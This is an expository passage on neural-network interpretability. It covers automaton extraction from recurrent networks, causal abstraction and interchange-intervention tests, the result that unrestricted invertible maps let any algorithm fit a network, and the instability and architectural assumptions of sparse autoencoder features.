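At each epoch they extracted an automaton, treating two hidden states as the same if they were closer than a cutoff. Before training, the automaton had few states and random outputs, as one would expect from small weights. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training sequence. States began to merge just as the training error reached zero. When enough had merged to make the automaton finite, the error fell for all sequence lengths at once.

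They explain merging by the continuity of the network. Suppose two sequences should give the same output, and the network is right about only one of them. Moving the second hidden state towards the first brings its output closer to the correct one, so gradient descent tends to pull the two together. In their simplified model, two states merge completely if the sequences require the same outputs after every continuation and

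C < N · G^(n − m)

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, m is the length of the shorter sequence and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G, which is below 1, is the factor by which one step shrinks distances at the start of training, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. The right-hand side grows with m, so longer sequences should merge first. It is also larger with more data and smaller initial weights. The experimental results matched on each point, and van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for tasks from randomly generated automata.

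All 103,460 pairs that merged required the same outputs after every continuation. This agreement is largely expected, because a network that fits its training data can hardly put two sequences at almost the same point if they need different outputs. The merging itself is more informative, because the networks could have fitted the data without it. Networks with larger initial weights or less data also fitted all their training sequences, but they kept the full tree and did no better than chance on sequences of 100 symbols.

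The cutoff was 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states, and van Rossem and Saxe report results for only that value. They checked whether the number of states fell simply because all the hidden states were moving closer together, which could happen with a fixed cutoff, and found that the average distance between them never shrank during training. Merrill and Tsilivis had seen a similar pattern for the first six languages, where further training tended to reduce the number of states with κ fixed and accuracy already at 100%. A constant tolerance can't explain a change over time, so the merging must be a change in the network.

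Success on long sequences is stronger evidence, because measuring it requires no cutoff. If nearby states drifted apart, as they did in Kolen's chaotic example, the network would eventually confuse odd with even. The network was trained on ten steps and still works for 10,000, so the differences that remain inside a merged state don't grow enough to change its answer.

The final automaton had far more than two states because many that could have merged never did, and it became the two-state parity machine only after minimization. A stricter cutoff would presumably have produced more states. The analyst's tolerance therefore affects how many states the network appears to have, but not the fact that it keeps odd and even histories apart indefinitely.

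The same procedure gave a much less secure result for a transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96. The states in its hidden layer did not clearly merge, while the number of states in its attention pattern rose and then fell. But van Rossem and Saxe had to choose the threshold carefully, because a much larger or smaller one gave either a single state or a separate state for every input throughout training. A transformer also has no recurrent step to keep merged states together, so even a stable count would not have given the transitions of an automaton.

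## Testing an algorithm by intervention, and why unrestricted maps always pass

To test whether part of a transformer plays the role of a variable in an algorithm, researchers can change that part and watch the output. Putnam's critics wanted a test of this kind because its result depends on what a system would do as well as what it did. But in 2025 researchers proved that an analyst who may use any invertible map can always pass the test.

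### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. To run the model, we set the inputs and compute the remaining variables from them. An *intervention* overrides a variable's rule, usually with a fixed value, and the variables downstream are then computed using the new value. A neural network is a causal model with one variable for each unit, and we can write most algorithms as causal models too.

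*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses interventions to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two, storing their sum at some location, and then adding the third. To test this, an analyst runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activity at that location, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) and inserts the saved activity at the same location. If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This is an *interchange intervention*, and the hypothesis must correctly predict the output for every pair of inputs. Showing only that the sum can be read from the activations would prove less, because a network might store a sum that it never uses.

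They then applied the method to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The first, based on the language model BERT, got 88% of the test set right and partly matched the structure of a logical algorithm for the task. The second, an LSTM, got 46% right and showed no such match.

In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues write the general requirement as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

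Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ converts the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation has the same form as the earlier one for implementation maps, with an intervention in place of a step. If we intervene on the network, run it and convert the result with τ, we should get the same values as when we make the matching intervention on the algorithm and run that.

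*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't tell us where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. *Constructive abstraction* adds that information by giving each variable its own group of units, with no overlaps, and a separate map from the activations in that group to the variable's values. Some units may belong to no group.

### A network small enough to check by hand

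Researchers call the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects *hierarchical equality*. With binary inputs A1 to A4, the obvious algorithm becomes a circuit. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match and 0 if they differ, and B2 compares A3 and A4 in the same way. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

The network that Geiger and colleagues wrote down for this task has two hidden layers. Every unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The first hidden layer has these four units:

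- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
- h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

Let p = h1 + h2, which is the size of the difference within the first pair, and let q = h3 + h4, the same for the second pair. The four units of the next layer hold ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

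The implementation map assigns C = 1 to y = 0 and C = 0 to any positive y. The binary inputs give only four cases.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Before the last ReLU | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| differs | matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| matches | differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| differs | differs | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

The two 0.99 weights have to be negative. If they were positive, the last row would give 1.98, which the map would wrongly assign to C = 0.

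The network also passes the intervention test. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second differs, so y is 0.01 and C is 0. Replacing h1 and h2 with their values from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0), which are 1 and 0, makes p equal to 1, so y falls to 0 and C becomes 1. The circuit gives the same result, because setting B1 to 0 when B2 is already 0 makes them equal. The output depends on h1 and h2 only through p, and on h3 and h4 only through q, so the table covers every possible swap between binary inputs.

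The match can fail with other inputs. If both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other, y is positive and the network gives the wrong answer. The circuit is therefore an abstraction of this network only on a particular range of inputs, and an analyst who tested only binary inputs wouldn't discover that limit.

### A variable that only a translation supplies

Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task. Its variable D1, like B1, records whether the first pair matches. Its other inner variable, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output C copies D2. No variable records whether the second pair matches, and nothing in the circuit depends on D1.

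A *translation* re-describes a system's variables with an invertible function, so no information is lost. For this circuit, let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. D2 is 1 when the two pairs show the same relation and 0 otherwise, so we can combine it with D1 to work out whether the second pair matches. We can also recover D2 from B1 and B2, since D2 is 1 exactly when they are equal. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, which is correct because the first pair matches and the second doesn't.

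Suppose we now want to set B1 to 0. In the first circuit, this would make C equal to 1. In the second circuit, forcing D1 to 0 leaves C at 0, because nothing depends on D1. It also changes the translated B2 from 0 to 1, although we meant to leave B2 alone. The correct intervention has two parts:

1. Fix D1 at 0.
2. Replace the rule for D2 with one that gives 1 when A3 and A4 differ, and 0 when they match.

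On our input, D2 becomes 1, so C becomes 1 and B2 stays at 0. To set B1 to 1 instead, we would fix D1 at 1 and make D2 equal 1 when A3 and A4 match. Changing the single variable B1 after the translation therefore means both fixing D1 and changing how D2 is computed before it.

Geiger and colleagues define implementation by combining the two ideas. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. The analyst must specify which class of translations to allow. If every translation is allowed, the second circuit implements the first, even though the second circuit's record of whether the first pair matches has no effect on its answer. They acknowledge that many people will feel strongly that it doesn't, and suggest that this feeling is really about what makes a good explanation.

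Without translations, the method would be simpler but would miss much of what trained networks do. Training tends to spread each piece of information over many units, and each unit carries parts of several pieces. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers found no groups of units that could serve as B1 and B2, but they found the variables after rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer, which is a very mild translation.

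### Letting a search choose the map

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds the right rotation by training, since nobody could guess it by looking at the activations. The analyst picks a layer and decides how many coordinates to give each variable. The alignment map φ then converts the layer's activations into these coordinates. Each test works as follows.

1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the layer's activations for each.
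2. Apply φ to both sets of activations.
3. In the base's new description, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the source.
4. Apply the inverse of φ, put the result back into the network, and let it finish.

The analyst then makes the matching intervention on the algorithm, taking the variable's value from the source and everything else from the base. If the network's output differs from the algorithm's, gradient descent adjusts φ to bring them closer. The network's own weights never change.

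*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of tests on held-out input pairs in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Guessing gives 50% on a task with two equally common answers. The score depends only on outputs. DAS does not separately check that the chosen coordinates hold the variable's value, and researchers usually treat a high IIA as enough evidence that they do.

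The second circuit would score 100% if we applied these steps to it with the translation above. Swapping B1 and then converting back changes D2, which C copies. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the circuit compares each pair and then compares the results.

### Any algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when φ can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

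1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could list them one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer, so no information about the input disappears on the way.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it without a tie.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
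5. The network solves the task.

The theorem requires the network and the algorithm to both solve the task, so it lets an analyst claim that a network for addition is running any addition algorithm, but not a subtraction algorithm. The theorem also covers only interventions whose values come from actual inputs, or from runs in which the analyst has already made other interventions of this kind. DAS uses the same restriction.

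Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if we treat its numbers as exact. Not every network meets it, because a ReLU can turn many different values into zero. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, where a few words may be impossible to output, although this seems to be rare in practice.

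### How the proof works

With binary inputs, the hierarchical equality task has 16 possible inputs, numbered 0 to 15. Suppose a network with a two-unit hidden layer solves the task. We want to show that it uses an algorithm with one inner variable, B1, which represents whether the first pair matches.

1. Let φ turn the activations for input number k into the pair (k, k). The second assumption ensures that the 16 patterns of activations are all different, so this is possible.
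2. Assign the first coordinate to B1 and leave the second one spare. To find the value of B1, look up which input has that number and check whether its first pair matches.
3. Swap the first coordinate of a source j into the description of a base k. The result is (j, k), and if j and k differ, no input produces it. We are therefore free to decide which activations it stands for.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer with B1 from input j and everything else from input k. Then let (j, k) stand for any unused pattern of activations that makes the network give this answer.

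Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). In binary, these are 2 and 8, so the swap gives (8, 2). The two values in the source's first pair differ, as do those in the base's second pair, so the algorithm outputs 1. We let (8, 2) stand for an activation pattern that makes the network output 1. The third assumption guarantees at least one such pattern, and there must be infinitely many, because a small enough change in the activations won't change the output.

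There are 240 of these mixed pairs. After handling them all, we define the rest of φ so that it is invertible everywhere, and the network passes every interchange test.

This construction doesn't depend on B1 being a sensible variable. To have the network use a variable for whether the first object is a 1, we would change the look-up in step 2 and recalculate the 240 answers in step 4. The network only has to produce different activations for different inputs and have some pattern of activations for each answer, while φ contains a table of everything the algorithm would do.

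The full proof extends this to several variables and layers, working from the input towards the output. It relies on there being more real numbers than items on any list, which lets every coordinate hold a separate label for each input and every mixture have its own activations. Chalmers's system of components that recorded everything had a similar design, but the proof avoids that system's size limit by using real numbers.

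Rounding to finite precision doesn't fix the test on a finite task. With a million inputs and one variable, about 10¹² mixtures need patterns, and a layer of 16 units with 32 bits each has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible patterns. An actual network might still have too few patterns that produce a particular answer, but the total number of patterns is unlikely to be the obstacle.

### Maps that a computer can learn

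The proof shows that a suitable φ exists, but gives no reason to think that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran DAS with three kinds of map. The simplest used the network's own units, chosen by a search for the best ones. The second was linear, in effect a rotation. The third was a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

They began with hierarchical equality, but made each object a list of four numbers instead of a single bit. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units and got more than 99% of its answers right. For the algorithm that compares both pairs, linear maps did well in the early layers and much worse in the third. An analyst might have concluded that the network compares the pairs early and has combined the results by the third layer. With the reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so there was no longer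 a drop in the third layer to support that conclusion.

More surprisingly, an untrained network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80% with the most complex map. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

They then turned to Pythia, a family of language models, and to sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it outputs the other name. They used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest ever learn the task.

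With random weights, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. Maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models after full training, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower because the activations of small models bunch together late in training, which makes the information harder for a map to extract.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers gave almost perfect IIA at every stage, including before the first step. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached that level only as training progressed. Linear maps gave almost perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

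This last pattern is the best evidence in these experiments that training changes something real. The algorithm and the test stayed the same, but as the model trained, simpler maps became sufficient. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model represents the variable linearly, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task.

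### Full marks for a network that can't do the task

The results for untrained models go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. If the analyst swaps nothing, applying φ and then its inverse returns the original activations, so the map can't correct a wrong answer. But every test in these experiments swaps something, and the map can influence what the network does with the resulting mixture. A network can therefore score 100% on IIA even if its accuracy without interventions is no better than chance.

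Strictly, the algorithm isn't an abstraction of such a network, because the two disagree under the empty intervention, which leaves the network unchanged. An analyst can catch this by checking the network's accuracy without interventions, so the random models mainly show that IIA is not enough by itself.

The same check doesn't help with a network that does solve the task. Sutter and colleagues have a stronger experiment for that case. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. Two different algorithms always give the same answer on this task. One checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, then whether the middle and last pairs both match, and accepts if either condition holds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and, separately, whether the first or last pair does, and accepts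 if both conditions hold.

They trained one network so that its second layer followed the first algorithm, and another so that its second layer followed the second algorithm. In each case, linear maps on that layer gave almost perfect IIA for the algorithm that the network really used. For the other algorithm, IIA was about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With the reversible network as the map, the difference almost vanished and either algorithm seemed to fit either network, so IIA could no longer show which algorithm each network had been trained to follow.

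### Where the maps failed

One algorithm solves hierarchical equality by first copying the whole first object into a variable. In the trained network, its IIA stayed near 50% with every map tested, even the largest reversible network.

The theorem appears to imply that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why theirs had failed. It scored no more than 55% even on its own training examples when there were 1,280,000 of them, but over 99% when there were only 1,000. It could evidently memorise a thousand swaps but not a million, and they conclude that it was too small for the complicated function in the proof.

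They also checked whether the network had lost information about the first object. It hadn't, at least in the sense that the theorem needs, because no two of the 1,280,000 inputs gave the same activations. But the network had pushed some inputs very close together when the task didn't require distinguishing them. Among the raw inputs, the closest pair that agreed on both equalities was about half as far apart as the closest pair that didn't. By the third layer, it was about 1/45 as far apart.

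This is a fact about what training did to the network, and the theorem doesn't take it into account. Under the second assumption, two patterns of activations count as different however close they are. But distance matters when a map has to be learned from examples, so the failures of such a map may be more informative about a network than its successes.

Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are. That is fair for this algorithm, but the maps for the other two algorithms were not hard to learn. They also worked on held-out examples, which a table of memorised swaps would not do. The most likely explanation is that the reversible network itself learned to compare the objects. A random network's activations still carry the information about its inputs, and a neural network attached to them can learn to use it.

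A map can fit the particular names in its training sentences and fail on new ones. In the Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences were different but shared many names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random model, while the trained model still gave a perfect score with the reversible network and a fairly high one with a linear map. Training such maps is also unreliable. Among five copies of the 410-million-parameter model with different random seeds, one learned the task but had a poor IIA with every map they tried. The researchers attributed this to the training of the map, which they hadn't tuned much.

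Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. An analyst who allows only linear maps assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and some networks don't. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction. An analyst who allows every map will find whatever algorithm they look for. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead.

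### Putnam's argument with interventions

The theorem is much harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock, whose map covered only a single run. The map in the theorem covers every input on the list and every swap between them, including several swaps at once. It also gives each variable its own coordinate, which the analyst can change without changing the others. A simple interventionist view judges an explanation by the control it gives and the what-if questions it answers. Geiger and colleagues remark that, on this view, nothing is wrong with such a map.

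In another way the theorem is weaker than Putnam's claim, because it covers only systems that solve the task, and a rock doesn't. The theorem is closest to his fallback claim about systems with the right input-output behaviour, which Chalmers repaired by adding an input memory. A network that meets the second assumption already has such a memory, since its activations are different for every input. But the variables defined by the theorem's map affect the output through the network's remaining layers, while the tape in Chalmers's example didn't affect what the device printed.

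Chalmers's requirement that each component have its own physical region would block the construction, because every coordinate in the proof depends on all the units in its layer. Interpretability researchers gave up this requirement when they allowed translations, since even a rotation violates it. The theorem shows what else is allowed if no other restriction replaces it.

Geiger and colleagues accept the result and keep their definition. They compare the theorem to results in control theory and related fields which say that any system that behaves well enough must contain a model of its surroundings. People usually welcome those results, even though the results don't restrict the mapping between the system and the model either. On this reading, the proof shows how to control a network in terms of any algorithm for its task. True claims about implementation are then easy to find, and researchers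 have to identify the ones that explain something.

However, the recipe gives the analyst an odd kind of control. In the example with 16 inputs, the analyst has to calculate the algorithm's answers to all 240 swaps before making the first one. The network then returns those answers. If the analyst had started from a different algorithm, the network would have returned that algorithm's answers just as reliably.

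## Feature dictionaries and thresholds as discretizations

An analyst has to name an algorithm's variables before testing it by intervention. Nobody has an algorithm to propose for most of what a large language model does, so researchers often train a second network to find candidate variables. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

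### From a vector to a list of features

An SAE takes an activation vector x from one place in a model and processes it in three steps, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

1. The encoder gives every feature a score, using a matrix of weights and a bias.
2. A rule sets most of the scores to zero. Features whose value stays above zero are "on", and f is the list of all the values.
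3. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction, which is a fixed vector, and adds up the results and a bias to give x̂, an approximation of x.

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features are on or their values increase, and λ sets its weight.

The rule in step 2 differs between types of SAE. ReLU keeps every positive score, so it needs the penalty to keep the list short. TopK keeps the k highest scores and needs no penalty. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for that feature. Suppose four features score 2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5. ReLU leaves three of them on, TopK with k = 2 leaves two, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 leaves one. Under TopK, whether a feature is on depends on the other features' scores,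 so a feature that scores 0.9 can be on for one input and off for another.

Each set of "on" features is a cell in a partition of the activation space. With 16,384 features and 64 on at a time, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible sets. Feature values can still vary within a cell, so an SAE keeps more information than a finite partition does. An analyst who reports only that the "legal text" feature was on discards much of this information.

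The analyst chooses the layer, the training text, the number of features, the rule, and either k or λ. Training then determines the directions, which leaves the analyst much less freedom than Putnam had with the rock. The features are labeled after training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), for example, a language model reads up to 15 passages in which a feature is most strongly active and writes a short description. The feature may also be weakly active in thousands of passages that were not used to write the label.

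### Features that split and combine

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A drop in error meant that the feature carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise meant that it duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

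They found both kinds. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768 features. One of these activated on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, about twice the rise in the larger one. The missing features are therefore a real gap in the smaller dictionary, and an analyst who chose that size would have overlooked something in the activations rather than invented it.

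Other features in the larger dictionaries rearrange what the smaller ones already contain, either by narrowing a single feature or by combining several. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, while a dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, such as "blue square".

A penalty that adds up the feature values is lower when the dictionary has a feature for each combination. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a blue square is their sum. The six-feature dictionary represents the blue square with two features, each with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2. The nine-feature dictionary uses a single feature that points halfway between the two directions and has a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct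 the blue square perfectly, but switching from six features to nine makes the same model appear to have a "blue square" unit instead of separate "blue" and "square" units.

Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

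This is good evidence that the Einstein feature isn't indivisible. It is weaker evidence that its parts are indivisible, because the second SAE also had its own settings (2,304 features, with about four active at a time) and left 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

### Different seeds, different features

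Changing only an SAE's random initialization also changes its features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features when they had 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia 160M, but only 30% when they had 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B.

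Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so an accurate description doesn't show that another run would find the same feature.

A larger replication by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, had less discouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their dictionaries were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, who had found that smaller dictionaries share more features. They also compared only the decoder directions. Both studies used a cosine cutoff of 0.7 to decide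 whether two features were the same. That cutoff is a choice, and a stricter one lowers the count.

Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. The proportions of stable and unstable features depend on the rule and on how many features are active.

| Type of SAE | Features on | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
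|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training doesn't remove the instability. For the TopK SAE with 64 active features, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different axes for the same region. In a plane, many pairs of directions can serve as axes, and a new run may produce a different pair. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 nearly always reappeared from one SAE to the next, but a feature found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

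In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region. But this region is much less like a plane, since its effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's, compared with 80% for stable features. Differences in axes between runs probably explain some of the instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that they explain all of it.

As a remedy, they pool the features from several runs, remove duplicates, and build a new SAE from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Pooling reduces the influence of the seed, but every run still uses the same rule.

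### Shapes that an encoder can pick out

A ReLU feature is on wherever its score is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model places years in order along a straight line. No ReLU feature can be on for the 1960s alone, because any boundary that includes them also includes all earlier years or all later ones. An SAE might instead learn one feature for "1960 onwards" and another for "1970 onwards", and an analyst might conclude that the model represents years by starting dates.

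TopK SAEs have a different limitation when the encoder has no biases. They can't separate two concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from zero, because doubling an activation vector doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged.

Hindupur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that an encoder's architecture determines the shapes of the regions where its features can be on. Each feature can match a single concept only if the model arranges its concepts in those shapes. An analyst who picks an architecture is therefore assuming something about the model's geometry, knowingly or not.

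*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts standard SAEs, which assume that concepts are directions, with methods that treat concepts as points. For example, the names of the weekdays form a circle in GPT-2's activations. A few directions can span the plane that contains the circle, or a set of points can mark positions around it. Both descriptions can be accurate, but only the one that uses points has a "Tuesday" unit.

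Korznikov and colleagues showed that the choice of rule can greatly affect which features an SAE finds, even when the data are built from a list of directions. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other types, including JumpReLU, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

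JumpReLU features were more stable than TopK features on GPT-2, so an SAE can give consistent results without finding the right units. The artificial data may have suited TopK unusually well, but they show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well even when almost all of its features are wrong.

### Readable features in random transformers

Kolen's untrained recurrent network had clusters that matched a grammar, and random language models passed the alignment tests of Sutter and colleagues. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which of several passages had the right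 words marked.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, but in the smallest, random weights scored lower. A control in which every word received fresh random numbers scored close to chance, so the test does not give high scores to everything. The random models evidently keep enough of the text's structure for an SAE to find readable features in it.

Each feature in the random models tended to be active for only one word or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models were active for a wider variety of words. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

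Gerasimov and colleagues found a clearer difference by changing the seed. When they repeated their procedure on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although many descriptions still scored well. Whether features reappear across seeds therefore depends on something the network learned in training, but this doesn't show that the network uses each stable feature as a separate unit.

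### What editing a feature shows

The best defence of SAE features is that changing them has predictable effects. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable features, then random groups of four times as many unstable features. Removing the stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions. So stable features, as a group, contain most of the information at that layer that matters for the output. But switching off a "blue square" feature would do damage whether the model had a single unit for it or two units that often occur together.

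More precise edits test whether a feature can change one fact and leave others alone. Korznikov and colleagues used the RAVEL benchmark, where a search picks which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others. Ordinary SAEs with at least 160 active features scored about 0.72 to 0.74.

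Korznikov and colleagues then fixed the feature directions at random values and trained everything else. These SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62, which they call surprisingly good. But an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail completely at one half of the task and succeed completely at the other. Relative to that baseline, learned directions did substantially better than random ones.

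Another version let each direction move, provided it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It scored up to 0.78, as well as or better than an ordinary SAE, and its descriptions were almost as accurate (0.88 against 0.90). These directions are only partly random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Still, the result shows that many different dictionaries can support the same edits. A successful edit is therefore evidence that a feature's direction affects the output, but not that the model itself divides its activity into those features.

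Some features also recur in other models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Junxuan Wang and colleagues that matched SAE features across language-model architectures. Such matches make it unlikely that a feature is an accident of one training run. They could come from a shared mechanism, or only from text patterns that both models learned.

### Where to stop pruning

To explain a behaviour, analysts must also trace how features affect one another. The result is a *circuit*, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as a minimal part of the network's graph that is responsible for a task. An analyst can build one by estimating how much each connection contributes to the behaviour and removing those below a threshold.

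The size of a "minimal" circuit depends on how much of the behaviour it has to preserve. Suppose five connections contribute 50%, 30%, 10%, 6% and 4% of an effect. A threshold of 20% leaves two connections and 80% of the effect, while a threshold of 5% leaves four connections and 96%. The contributions are facts about the network, but the analyst's threshold determines how many parts the circuit has. The choice of threshold would matter less if there were usually a wide gap between large and small contributions. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words and found that the influence of these vectors was a matter of degree.

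Redundancy causes a further problem. If either of two connections is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one has no effect. Testing them one at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, but pruning both would destroy the behaviour. If the analyst retests after each removal, the connection tested second stays in the circuit, so which connection the circuit includes depends on the order of testing.

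A circuit built from SAE features also depends on every choice made in building the dictionary. If a larger dictionary replaces "blue" and "square" with "blue square", two nodes in the graph become one, even at the same pruning threshold.

### From full decomposition to partial readings

The laboratories that did much of this work have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but this has proven difficult. It now favours work likely to help with safety within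 about 18 months. Lindsey also cites practical pressures, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, so the team did not change its priorities only because of problems with features.

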